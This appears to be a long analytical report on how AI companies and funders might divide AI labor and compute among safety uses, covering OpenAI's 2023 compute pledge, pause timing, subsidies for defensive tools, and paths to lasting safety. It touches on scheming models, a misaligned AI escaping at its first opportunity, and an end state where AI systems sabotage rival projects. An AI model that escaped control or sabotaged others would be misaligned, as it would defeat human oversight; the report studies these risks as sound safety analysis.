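Some uses don't help until they get a minimum amount of labor, so giving every use a share, as logarithmic returns would suggest, isn't always sensible. Half of a treaty inspection system, for example, may be worth nothing. If a use needs 40 units of labor before it helps at all, a company that has only 20 to give it should either find another 20 or drop the project.

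The uses also affect one another, but the formula just adds their benefits together. For example, better evaluation makes alignment research more productive by showing which alignment methods work.

How much weight to give each use is the least certain part. Carlsmith and the roadmap both treat safety research as the most important use, but neither gives weights for the whole range. The roadmap comes closer, because it proposes how to divide research effort in its first two phases among several kinds of safety research, tests and demonstrations of capabilities, and buying time. It leaves out defense of the outside world. The roadmap also includes a low-confidence guess that half of the expected value of studying models that resemble schemers comes from models that scheme without having been trained to, a third from looser analogies, and a sixth from models that researchers train to act like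 schemers. Larsen and Greenblatt expect to move effort to whichever of these proves most promising.

A company that is unsure of a weight can still use the rule by taking an average. If it thinks the weight for defense is equally likely to be 1 or 3, it should use 2, so the division in the example stays the same. It should also be ready to change the division when it learns more.

### Using AI labor now or waiting for better AI

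Better models will do more safety work with the same chips, so a safety team might want to save some of its compute for later. Chip time can't be stored, but the team can save money instead, or let other teams use its chips now in return for more chip time later. The second option works only if managers honor the agreement.

Suppose a project would take today's AI systems 12 months, but in six months a new model will be able to do the same work twice as fast on the same chips. If the team starts now, it does half of the project with the old model in six months and the rest with the new one in three, finishing after nine months. If it waits for the new model, it finishes after 12 months but uses the chips for only six. Waiting saves a third of the compute and delays the result by three months. A team short of chips might accept that delay, but a company that expects to need the result in ten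 months should not.

This assumes that the new model can build on the old one's work. If it has to start again, the early work is wasted. Carlsmith lists "premature effort" among his lesser worries about using AI for safety. People might lose precious time by trying before AI can really help, or by doing work that they could have done far more efficiently after one more improvement. But he also says that AI becomes useful gradually, and that people should do as much as they can at every stage.

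Forethought similarly expects AI to make some current safety work obsolete, so people could concentrate on other things and leave that work until AI can do it cheaply. It suggested in 2025 that about 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on speeding up helpful AI applications, and that more than half could reasonably do so once those applications become very important.

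Work usually shouldn't be delayed if a slow human step has to follow it, as when governments must agree on a device after it is designed. A batch of alignment experiments that a better model could later run in a week can more safely wait, unless people need the results sooner to decide what to do.

### When to use up the lead

A company has the same choice about when to slow down. Larsen and Greenblatt recommend saving most of the pause for Min-H, the lowest capability at which a handoff could work, because each month of pause produces more safety research then. Carlsmith sees the appeal but questions whether the total amount of restraint is fixed. An early slowdown gives people practice in coordinating and building coalitions. It may also leave useful infrastructure and make it easier to adopt policies that once seemed unrealistic.

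As a rough calculation, suppose a company can pause for six months in total. The roadmap estimates that safety research will average about three times its normal speed before AI can fully take over coding. Assume it reaches ten times normal speed at Min-H, which is within the range the roadmap implies. If the company saves all six months for Min-H, it gets as much safety research as people alone could do in 60 months. If it pauses for one month early and five months at Min-H, it gets 3 + 50 = 53 months' worth, so the practice from the early pause would have to make up for the other seven.

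The early pause looks wasteful only if the company is certain to pause later. If the chance of a later pause is 50%, saving everything for Min-H is worth 30 months of research on average. With an early pause, the average is 3 months plus 50 months times the probability of pausing later. The early pause is therefore better if practice raises that probability from 50% to more than 54%.

So even a small improvement in a company's ability to stop could justify some early practice. But an early pause could make stopping harder if it seemed to achieve nothing and rivals gained ground. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 do not settle whether early practice helps. The first may have made the second easier, but a new security incident had also given the company a reason to stop.

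Waiting for the most useful moment also requires someone to recognize it. Carlsmith notes in a footnote that it may be too hard to tell when one is in the sweet spot. A company that planned to pause there could pass through it during an ordinary round of training without noticing.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise to reserve compute for safety. It created a "superalignment" team to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. The announcement, as quoted in Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024), promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date". The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and run it on vast amounts of compute, so the pledged compute was largely meant for AI labor.

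The team lasted less than a year. About six people who knew how it worked told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never provided the promised compute and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of an investigation by *The New Yorker*, puts the team's share at 1 to 2%. That figure is secondhand, but it is consistent with what Fortune's sources said. Both team leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Fortune later recalled that Leike wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into broader research.

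The promise was also vague. One person quoted by the news site Quartz said OpenAI never made clear whether, over the four years, it meant 20% each year or 5% each year.

Even on a generous reading, OpenAI's promise would have covered a quickly shrinking share of its compute. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. A permanent reservation of 20% of the 2023 total would have been about 20,600 chips, which is 5% of the company's compute in 2024 and just over 1% in 2025. These shares would be larger if OpenAI also counted chips it had ordered but not yet received, as it may have done. A promise of a fixed percentage of its total compute at any given time would have grown with the company.

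### What companies disclosed in 2025 and 2026

The clearest recent figure is Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its R&D compute went to safety in one week of July 2026. Anthropic decided what counted as safety, and one week may not be typical.

Six percent can still be a large amount. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its compute spending is growing fourfold each year. If half of that $10 billion went to R&D, roughly the R&D share of OpenAI's compute in 2025, then 6% of the R&D spending would be about $300 million a quarter, though Anthropic's real figure could be quite different.

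In August 2026, OpenAI said that its new safety monitoring added about 20% to its computing needs (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This overhead is different from the 2023 pledge, though the two are easy to confuse. If a job needs 100 chips, the company uses about 20 more to monitor the AI systems doing it. Those extra chips may make the job safer, but they aren't used to look for new alignment methods.

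Some commitments are in money. In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research set up by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, individual projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, and some may also get computing resources. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, pledged $1 billion over a year for health research and for reducing AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health. Neither figure measures how much of its own compute OpenAI uses for safety research.

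OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published that share for 2025 or 2026. Nor does any major developer seem to have published the share of its staff who work on safety, or how it divides AI labor among alignment research, evaluation, defense and the other uses. Outsiders therefore can't compare any company's division with one like 60, 20 and 20. Stanford University's AI institute also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training data or the length of training for several of their most resource-intensive models (Stanford HAI, 2026).

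Outsiders have tried to estimate AI companies' safety effort from their publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify research by title, using blog posts for OpenAI and Anthropic and papers for Google DeepMind. It warns against comparing DeepMind directly with the other two, since a company may choose to put safety work on its front page. Publications also reveal little about compute, since a short paper may have needed thousands of chips. Some work, such as securing model weights, may never be published.

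### Who decides, and why capabilities tend to win

Senior managers usually decide which teams get chips, as OpenAI's did when they turned down the superalignment team's requests. A company's board can overrule them, and governments can impose conditions. But a safety team with only a promise of chips can do little when another team needs the same chips for a product launch.

Carlsmith lists "inadequate investment" as one of his main practical worries. AI might be able to help a great deal with safety, but companies and governments might invest too little in that work compared with their other priorities.

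Companies have an incentive to give safety too little labor, because a company keeps most of the revenue from a better model, while everyone benefits if it prevents a catastrophe. Suppose that capabilities research has a weight of 10, equal to the combined weight of the safety uses in the example. With logarithmic returns, each should get half of the labor. But if the company counts only a tenth of the safety benefit, because the rest goes to other people, the safety weight falls to 1 and safety gets 1/11 of the labor, or about 9%. Managers who consider only the company's own gains and losses would choose this division even if they weren't reckless.

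Competition adds to the pressure, because AI labor spent on capabilities can produce better AI labor. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Dario Amodei as saying that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" once AI systems help build their successors. A company that believes this will be especially reluctant to give up chips during an intelligence explosion, when safety research would need them most.

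A commenter in the forum discussion *Does this imply that fewer safety people should quit leading labs* guessed that a team of about ten safety researchers at an unsympathetic company might get 0.3% of its compute. If the team made up 1% of the staff, it might start with a claim to 1% of the compute. The commenter lowered this share partly because the team's work would need less compute, and partly because it would be less useful to the company than other researchers' work. At OpenAI's size in 2025, 0.3% would have been equivalent to about 5,000 H100 chips. The commenter thought such a team could still do useful work.

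Safety teams may also get less AI labor and compute if they haven't planned how to use them. When a new model can suddenly do the work of thousands of researchers, a capabilities team will probably have a long list of experiments waiting. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the safety teams in a government-led project to prepare similar lists before then, as part of a plan for automated research that the project's board would have to approve. When she wrote in 2025, no AI company had published a detailed plan of this kind that outsiders could audit.

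Commercial pressure weakens some safety uses more than others. Companies have good reason to pay for monitoring that prevents an embarrassing break-in and for tests they must finish before releasing a product. They gain much less from repairing a hospital's software or developing inspection devices for a treaty that would slow them down. A government or donor with a small amount of AI labor should therefore consider what companies are already doing. If companies run plenty of capability tests but do almost nothing on treaty inspection, additional labor will probably reduce risk more in inspection, even if testing is more important overall.

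## Ways to bring the safety uses forward

Governments, donors and companies can help a safety tool arrive sooner by paying for the data it needs, promising to buy it, or changing rules that would delay it. Bringing risk-reducing applications forward relative to risk-creating ones is called differential acceleration.

### Why the market may be late

Companies will build many useful tools without encouragement. Forethought finds it hard to imagine bringing an important application forward by decades, because the market usually delivers valuable products soon after they become possible. Extra effort might bring the most profitable or fashionable applications forward by only weeks or months, but it might gain many months or even years for applications that few customers would pay for.

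A device for inspecting data centers has almost no buyers until governments sign a treaty that requires inspections, and governments may not sign until they have seen the device work. Similarly, a company that screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences pays for the screening, but most of the benefit goes to people who will never be its customers.

Economists call this kind of protection a public good, because people benefit whether or not they pay. *Preparing for Launch*, an essay from the American think tank Institute for Progress, argues that markets tend to undersupply public goods. It put funding for technical research on AI misuse and misalignment at about $100 million a year. Companies also tend to build on existing technology. Ditta, summarizing the economist Daron Acemoglu, notes that this is cheaper for them but may not help society the most.

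The economic argument for intervening comes from research on jobs. *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) examines how to guide innovation so that it raises demand for workers. It finds that steering is more valuable when the social safety net is less efficient. If a government could costlessly compensate everyone who lost out, it could let companies maximize output and then redistribute the gains.

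In a 2021 draft, Korinek and Stiglitz describe a company that chooses a technology, represented by a number *A*, to maximize its output *F*(*A*). It stops increasing *A* when a further increase adds no output, so *F*′(*A*) = 0. If the government taxes each unit of *A* at a rate τ, which is negative for a subsidy, the company stops when *F*′(*A*) = τ.

Suppose a company that does *A* units of work on a security tool earns 8*A* − *A*². It will choose *A* = 4, which maximizes its earnings. If each unit also saves other people 4, the total benefit to everyone is highest at *A* = 6, and a subsidy of 4 per unit would lead the company to choose that amount.

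Steering is easier to justify here than in the Korinek and Stiglitz model. In that model, the market starts out efficient, and the government sacrifices some output to help poorer workers. But a market in which companies ignore benefits to other people is already inefficient. The right subsidy is hard to set, since nobody knows how much an inspection device would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

A government could also support the wrong technology. *Picking Winners* (Ericson, 2020) shows that supporting particular technologies can make society better off even when the market has information that policymakers lack. The result is theoretical, so it doesn't identify which tools a government should support.

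### What a few months are worth

Forethought argues that even a small gain in time could be crucial if it means a protective capability arrives before the matching threat. Suppose attackers will be able to exploit a type of flaw in 12 months, and hospitals will have a tool to remove it in 14. If a donor brings the tool forward by three months, hospitals will have it a month before attackers can exploit the flaw.

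Nobody knows when the tool or the threat will arrive. If the tool is equally likely to arrive at any time from a year before the threat to a year after it, speeding it up by three months raises the chance that it arrives first from 50% to 62.5%.

But shortening a long gap between a threat and the protection against it can reduce risk more than closing a short one. Suppose each month without protection carries a 5% risk of disaster. Closing a two-month gap lowers the total risk by about 10 percentage points. Shortening an eight-month gap to five months lowers it by about 11, even though the threat still comes first. Having protection before the threat matters most if the harm is likely to happen as soon as it becomes possible, for example if a misaligned AI would take its first opportunity to escape.

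A delay also matters more when AI is improving faster, because attackers gain more during each month that defenders wait.

A defense protects people only once they start using it, so IFP recommends different strategies for cybersecurity and biology. It thinks speeding up defense may be enough in cybersecurity, because defenders can deploy new tools quickly. That seems optimistic for hospitals that take more than a year to install a patch. In parts of biology, attackers seem to have the advantage, and vaccines and far-UVC lamps would reach people slowly. So IFP also wants to keep some dangerous capabilities from spreading, for instance by having DNA suppliers screen orders and customers.

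Early warning can give extra time to prepare without speeding up any technology. IFP uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between the first evidence of a new capability and its wide availability. If an AI company saw worrying biological skills in an early version of a model, governments could use the buffer to stockpile protective equipment and expand sewage testing.

### Four ways to speed up an application

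One of Forethought's four methods is to provide better data and ways of scoring a task. For example, AI that looks for new pathogens in sewage needs metagenomic data, which cover all the genetic material in a sample. IFP's *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of project proposals, includes a plan to generate these data.

A funder could pay several cities to sequence their sewage every week. It could then insert simulated traces of an outbreak into copies of the data and score AI systems on how soon they detect the outbreak and how many false alarms they raise. Developers would then have training data and a benchmark to aim for. Forethought suggests that a prize for better benchmarks might sometimes do more good than collecting the data directly.

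People can also get more out of an existing model by training it further or by building scaffolding, software that divides a job into steps and gives the model tools for them. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* proposes a system that tracks how reliable public figures are. It would collect their past statements, sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises, and compare them with what happened. Public figures might then be more careful, because they would expect someone to check what they say.

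The next model may make such scaffolding unnecessary. Forethought thinks the scaffolding can still be worth building if it helps during a critical period or produces data that speeds up later work.

The third method is to secure enough compute. Forethought wants AI systems to help with "macrostrategy", large questions such as which new technologies will be dangerous and what rights digital beings should have. It thinks a combination of measures, including a willingness to spend far more than $100 million on running the models, could make this help available three to six months earlier. A research group could arrange to rent chips and get priority access to new models before demand for them rises.

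Money for chips would not be enough, because there are few good examples of strategic reasoning to train on, and few people can judge it well. One group of researchers has collected ratings of conceptual arguments from thoughtful people, but Forethought thinks useful training would probably take dozens of times as many. Forethought gives no calculation for the three to six months, so the figure is best treated as a guess.

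Finally, funders can remove barriers unrelated to AI. IFP notes that proving all critical infrastructure software secure would be extremely expensive today, but that better AI could suddenly make it affordable. It recommends measuring progress toward that point and fixing slow government purchasing in the meantime, so that agencies can use the new software when it is ready.

Murphy and Stone suggest that governments invest in technology that lets outside companies patch their customers' systems faster. A small hospital could then benefit without hiring security experts. In cyber defense, this may be a better use of money than improving the AI, which already finds flaws much faster than people fix them.

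### Public funding and guaranteed demand

Chan and colleagues name four ways for governments to support safety research and beneficial AI applications when existing incentives are too weak. They do not explain how each would work, so the last column of the table is this report's judgment.

| Method | What the government pays for | Who loses most if the project fails | A suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
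| Tax incentives | Part of what companies spend on approved work | The company | Extra security work at profitable companies |
| Compute allocations | Chip time | The government | Tests and verification research at universities and nonprofits |
| Prizes | The best entries, or the first to reach a goal | The competitors | Systems that find and patch software flaws |
| Advance market commitments | Finished products that customers want | The company | Patch-testing tools and far-UVC lamps |

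Tax incentives may be the easiest to abuse, because a company could label ordinary product development as safety research. Compute allocations are useful to groups that earn no profit and so would gain little from a tax break.

In an advance market commitment, a government or donor promises to help pay for a product that does not exist yet. The funder sets a price, a maximum quantity and a standard the product must meet, and pays nothing if no company succeeds.

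Suppose a company could spend $40 million developing a tool for testing patches on hospital equipment, with an 80% chance that it works. If it did, 2,000 hospitals would pay $10,000 each for it, and supplying each one would cost the company $2,000. The company would earn at most $16 million before development costs, so it has no financial reason to try.

Now the government promises to add $20,000 for each of the first 2,000 hospitals that buy a working tool. If the tool works and they all buy it, the company takes in 2,000 × $28,000 = $56 million. Allowing for the 20% chance of failure, its expected revenue is $44.8 million, which is more than the development cost. The government pays $40 million if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails. But if only half of the hospitals buy the tool, the company takes in $28 million and loses money even though the tool works.

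A commitment therefore works best when experts can test the product against a clear standard and customers are likely to use it. DNA-screening software could also qualify. An AI adviser on philosophy would not, because nobody could write a good enough standard. Data-center monitors are a harder case, since companies might doubt that governments would sign a treaty. Governments could reassure them by promising to buy a certain number of working monitors with or without a treaty.

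In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers had nearly finished developing the vaccines by then, so this is better evidence that a commitment can expand supply than that it can lead to an invention.

Operation Warp Speed, the US program for Covid-19 vaccines, also used guaranteed purchases. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of Pfizer's vaccine if regulators authorized it. IFP says the program, which also streamlined regulation, helped produce a vaccine in nine months, more than ten times the normal speed. The need for a vaccine was already obvious by then, but a government that wants protection against a future AI threat has to pay for it before most customers see the need.

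It would also have to sign the contract early. A company that expects the takeoff to last only a year has little reason to start a three-year project for a payment at the end.

### What existing programs have achieved

Competitions have the clearest record. No vehicle finished DARPA's first race for driverless vehicles in 2004, but five finished the next one in 2005. A Project Syndicate article quotes the agency's claim that the competitions helped create the research community that made fleets of autonomous vehicles nearly certain a decade later, but safety tools might be needed sooner than that.

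In DARPA's 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, the top three teams won a total of $8.5 million for their systems. DARPA and a US health research agency offered another $1.4 million, about a sixth as much, to help teams get the technology into real infrastructure. Adoption has been slow since then, which suggests that more of the money should have gone to it.

Other efforts are still at the planning stage. IFP published most of its *Launch Sequence* proposals in August 2025. One of them, The Great Refactor, would use AI to harden important open-source code against errors in how programs handle memory, which attackers often exploit. Another, Operation Patchlight, aims to give cyber defenders an advantage over attackers. Other proposals would protect American AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states, test models for hidden malicious behavior, and use hardware to verify how people use AI chips without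 exposing private data.

In January 2026 IFP asked for more ideas, in pitches of 200 to 400 words. It offers $10,000 for each proposal it publishes and $1,000 for a successful referral. It also introduces authors to donors and helps them find someone to lead the project. This is a cheap way to find good ideas, but someone still has to fund and carry out the projects before they protect anyone.

Even after a program is complete, it is hard to know how much sooner it produced a tool, because nobody can observe when the tool would have arrived without it. Funders could get some evidence by supporting a random selection of similar projects and comparing when the funded and unfunded ones finish.

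### Could it backfire?

Work on a safety application might speed up AI in general, leaving people less time to prepare for everything else. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that some applications, such as negotiation tools, have little to do with the main path of AI progress. Work on these might attract investment to AI, but it might also draw talented people away from more general AI research. For applications that do speed up AI, Forethought would weigh the lost time against the benefit of having the tool earlier.

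Suppose each month of lost preparation does 1 unit of harm, and having a forecasting tool a month earlier does 0.3 units of good. Bringing the tool forward by six months does 1.8 units of good, so the project does more good than harm if it speeds up AI in general by less than 1.8 months.

The reply is convincing for negotiation tools and for most work on adoption. It is weaker for tools that improve AI's judgment, including Forethought's own macrostrategy project. Poor judgment was the main weakness of the AI agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested, so training data that improved judgment might also speed up capabilities research. Forethought says only that the benefits will sometimes outweigh the drawbacks, so funders have to estimate both for each project.

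Another objection is that companies would have built the same tools anyway. Forethought accepts that a donor may replace private investment, or pay for something that will soon be cheap or obsolete. It answers that a temporary gain can matter at a crucial moment, and that the market may take a year or two to adjust. Donors can also choose applications that companies have little reason to fund, or work that AI will be slow to automate, such as biological experiments.

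This argument is a good reason to work on treaty inspection, but not to build another general forecasting system, since several startups are already competing to do that. Donors could instead pay for forecasting questions about AI accidents, which have less commercial value.

The hardest objection to answer is that the same tools could help attackers. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) points out that automated penetration testing, which tries to break into a network to expose its weaknesses, is useful to both attackers and defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

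Forethought's appendices do not directly address the risk that attackers will use the same tools. They argue that speeding up good applications is easier than slowing down bad ones because it needs no general agreement, and that almost everyone will support beneficial tools. But attackers don't need general agreement either, and they would also welcome a better tool for finding flaws.

Funders can reduce the risk of misuse by asking whether a tool would still protect people if attackers had it too. An installed software patch or an air-cleaning lamp would, but a system that finds software flaws would help only if defenders fixed them before attackers used them. Korinek's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, published by INET, suggests that governments could require researchers to assess how their inventions might affect workers. Governments could require a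 similar assessment of how soon attackers could use the results. Giving defenders early access to new models also helps, but only until attackers get equivalent ones.

Small groups seeking power are a different problem, because they may get the best tools through legitimate channels. Forethought's warning about coordination tools applies here, and very few people could afford an AI strategist that needs more than $100 million of computing. Publishing its findings would spread the benefits, but could also reveal military weaknesses. Forethought recommends that automated analysis of public information cover subjects such as treaty compliance and corporate lawbreaking, where publication helps the public, and avoid military capabilities and vulnerabilities. A nonprofit that chooses its own projects can follow this advice, but it doesn't stop a government or company from using the same methods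 in secret.

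## Lasting safety or only more time

A safety tool that arrives a few months early can prevent a disaster in those months, but it may not make the following decades any safer. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term existential security for "a place where existential risk is low and stays low", as quoted in *What is existential security*. His definition of existential risk includes extinction, as well as a collapse or a dystopia from which people could never recover.

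Ord distinguishes getting through the immediate danger from building lasting safeguards. AI labor could help with either. It could also just delay a dangerous step, leaving people to face the same danger later.

### Why lower risk is not enough

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the risk of an existential catastrophe is 1% a year. Humanity has a 37% chance of surviving a century and almost no chance of surviving a thousand years. If AI-designed defenses permanently halved the risk, the chance of surviving a century would rise to 61%, but the chance of long-run survival would still be close to zero.

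Now suppose the risk starts at 2% a year but halves every five years. Adding up the risk over all future time gives

0.02 × 5 / ln 2 ≈ 0.144

and the chance of never having a catastrophe is e^(−0.144), or about 87%. This assumes that the risk falls smoothly. If it fell in yearly steps, the answer would be 86%.

| Yearly risk | Survive 100 years | Survive 1,000 years | Survive indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
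| Constant 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| Constant 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 2%, halving every 5 years | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| 2%, halving every 20 years | 57% | 56% | 56% |

Ord makes the same point using risk per century. At a constant 1%, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk started at 1% but fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. *What is existential security* adds that the risk need not keep falling if it is already tiny. A risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year adds up to only about 1% over a trillion years.

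Ord thinks a steady decline in risk may be easier to achieve than it sounds, because some work reduces risk in many centuries at once. His examples include building institutions to manage existential risk and making civilization more prudent and patient. Carlsmith's doubts about general competence concern the risk of losing control of AI. Competence matters more over centuries, because institutions have time to improve and will face dangers nobody can identify yet.

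### What a delay is worth

Suppose the transition to superintelligence carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and the world is safe afterwards. If people go ahead immediately, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving. If they wait five years without making the transition safer, and other causes carry a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, the chance falls to 0.99⁵ × 0.8, or 76%. But if they use the five years to cut the transition risk to 10%, the chance rises to 86%. The delay is worthwhile if it brings the transition risk below about 16%.

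Lifland's estimates for *AI 2040* imply a much larger benefit. In them, the chance of avoiding an AI takeover rises from 25% in a race to 72% under Plan A. Other disasters during the slowdown would cancel that gain only if they had about a 65% chance of ending humanity's prospects.

A delay can also make the later transition more dangerous, because the world keeps building chips in the meantime. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo says that if a slowdown deal collapsed, companies might race with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as before. Plan A would address this by making the new data centers easy for the other side to destroy. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments carry out the plan.

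According to Axios, the scenario's authors believe that people can slow the development of superintelligence until the world is ready, but cannot prevent it. If they are right, people have to use the delay to reach a state in which risk stays low. Early AI systems might help them do this in several ways.

### Handing over to AI that aligns its successors

After a handoff, AI systems manage the development of their own successors, so a small flaw could grow from one generation to the next. Redwood Research hopes that if the first systems are aligned, wise and competent enough, they will instead make their successors more so, and the process will correct itself. Redwood calls the range of starting points from which this would happen the "Basin of Good Deference".

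The difference between lasting safety and more time is like the difference between falling and constant risk. Suppose each generation of AI has a 2% chance of producing a disastrously misaligned successor. After 100 generations, the chance that nothing has gone wrong is 13%. If the risk instead starts at 2% and halves with each generation, the chance that nothing ever goes wrong is 96%.

Redwood's post expresses fair confidence that something like this basin exists but says it may be very hard to reach. If the first systems start well inside it and have perhaps a month's lead over rivals, the post tentatively puts their chance of managing the risks above 90%. This guess assumes the hardest part has already gone well, so the chance that a company could safely hand over at all may be much lower.

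The AI systems would also need time to keep their successors trustworthy. Redwood Research says this might take negligible work, or ten times as much work as improving capabilities. In the second case, the AI systems could put only one-eleventh of their effort into capabilities. A reckless rival with the same resources could put in eleven times as much, unless the AI systems found a way to slow it down.

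Larsen and Greenblatt's roadmap outlines four end states in which the AI systems prevent a misaligned superintelligence. The last column of the table is a judgment about how each could fail.

| End state | What must hold | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals adopt the leader's alignment method | The method is cheap enough that they want to use it | It stops working on more capable AI, or one rival skips it |
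| The leader outraces all rivals | It can afford its safety work and still stay ahead | Haste produces a misaligned successor, or a rival catches up |
| Regulation stops unsafe rivals | Governments ban their projects or make everyone use the method | A secret project, or a government that repeals the rules |
| Sabotage stops rivals | The leader can disable every dangerous project | Retaliation, or rivals that rebuild |

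Only the first of these clearly leaves many independent groups with advanced AI. Sabotage might lead to a company taking over the world, which could itself be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense if the company ruled badly and nobody could remove it. Redwood Research wants the AI systems to let people make long-term decisions, such as how to govern Earth, and to keep accepting correction from a human group or institution. The outcome would then depend on which group or institution that was.

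Forethought has a related worry that people could use tools for making binding commitments to "lock in" choices before they are wise enough to choose well. Better AI advice might help, but one of the scenario's authors concedes in the AI Futures Project discussion that making AI competent at philosophy may be very difficult and may not happen by default. Under Plan A, many people would have years to work on this with roughly human-level AI, while a company with a lead of a few months would have much less time.

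### An international regime that lasts

Governments could instead try to prevent superintelligence for as long as necessary. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), Yudkowsky proposed that they shut down all large computer clusters used to train AI, track every chip sold, and limit how much computing power anyone, including governments and militaries, may use for training. They would have to keep lowering the limit as training methods became more efficient.

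If the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance kept halving every eight months, a limit of 100,000 chips would have to fall to three chips after ten years to remain equally strict. If the regime slowed research tenfold, the limit would have to fall only to about 35,000. A regime that lasts for decades therefore has to slow research as well as control chips.

One commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion wants to restrict advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearance, while American and Chinese officials watch each other's laboratories. Another participant asked what would happen if those researchers discovered an algorithm that could produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Both governments would know about it, and either could run it in secret. The deal would then survive only if each government feared misaligned AI enough not to run the algorithm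 even if it thought the other might. The first commenter replied that the main benefit of his restrictions is more time for someone to find "some miracle". He has no particular route to lasting safety in mind.

Plan A has a similar weakness, though it is more specific about how people would use the time. 80,000 Hours reports that the plan lets governments continue the pause indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. But Plan A also expects the deal to become fragile, so governments might not be able to continue the pause even though the plan allows it. A deal with a 3% chance of collapsing each year would more likely than not collapse within 23 years.

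If countries could destroy each other's new data centers, a country that broke the deal would gain less. This should deter deliberate cheating as long as most of the computing power remained within reach of attack. It would do less to stop officials from persuading themselves that ambiguous evidence of cheating means nothing.

### A lasting advantage for defense

If defense became much easier than attack, people could live with dangerous technology without banning it everywhere. The defenses would have to reach the people they protect and keep working as attackers improved, which is already difficult for hospital software. They would also have to cover every serious kind of attack. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he thinks misuse by weak actors is mostly manageable, except for biological weapons, where attackers may have the advantage.

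New inventions could reverse the balance. Suppose people sometimes invent technologies that threaten humanity, and each has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe before defenses are ready. Humanity would have a 74% chance of surviving ten such technologies and a 22% chance of surviving fifty. But if only ten are possible, the chance would never fall below 74%. Ord thinks humanity may run out of new dangerous technologies to discover.

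Superintelligence could bring that point closer by inventing the remaining technologies within a few years. Defenders would have very little time to prepare for each one. So a lasting advantage for defense might still need some of the restraint it was supposed to replace, at least until people had protection against the worst inventions.

### Enhanced human minds

AI labor could also help people become more capable. Carlsmith suggests using it to emulate human brains on computers, which is one of the roadmap's alternatives to a handoff. AI could help scan brains, map the connections between neurons and run the necessary animal experiments. He also mentions brain-computer interfaces and other biological methods. The enhanced people could then do alignment research or other safety work.

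Emulated people might think as fast as AI systems, so nobody would have to rely on an AI's judgment about questions that are hard to check. But the emulations would have to be faithful copies, and a misaligned AI that helped build them might alter their values in ways that are hard to notice. Larsen and Greenblatt suggest that it may be best to use closely controlled AI to create systems that do not scheme, and only then have those systems work on human enhancement.

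Enhanced people would still have to solve alignment or prevent others from building superintelligence, so this route depends on one of the others. It is also slow, perhaps taking three to five years, according to a guess in the roadmap. Redwood Research expects both emulated minds and a multi-decade pause to be harder to achieve than a successful handoff.

Greater intelligence might not make people more careful. In the AI Futures Project discussion, one of the scenario's authors worried that enhanced people might just race to superintelligence faster. He imagined a million people building it in their basements, with brain implants that had made them slightly insane. A commenter replied that if everyone's IQ were 45 points (three standard deviations) lower, the world would probably never have noticed the danger of superintelligence. A world with IQs that much higher might therefore see solutions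 that nobody can see now. The author thought such a change across the whole population was very unlikely even within 60 years.

The commenter's argument gives good reason to think that intelligence helps people understand the danger. But a less intelligent world might also never have built advanced AI, so the comparison does not show that more intelligence makes a world safer overall.

The same commenter suggested emulating a few wise people and trusting them to modify themselves into something that could prevent superintelligence. This would have much the same weakness as a handoff to AI. Each version would have to preserve the good values of the last, and unmodified people might be unable to intervene if one didn't.

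### One decisive act or many improvements

Some people think lasting safety requires a "pivotal act". The term usually means a "good gameboard-flipping action", one that changes the whole situation for the better, according to an update in the discussion *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth*. Yudkowsky's example, which he does not consider realistic, is to have an AI build tiny machines that melt the world's AI chips and stop anyone from making more.

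His case for such an act starts with his belief that people will have little time. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that people could solve alignment with 100 years and unlimited attempts, but that they are not on course to get it right on the "first critical try", when failure would be fatal. Even if one careful group succeeded, a careless one could build a misaligned superintelligence soon afterwards, so the careful group would have to use its AI to stop everyone else from building one.

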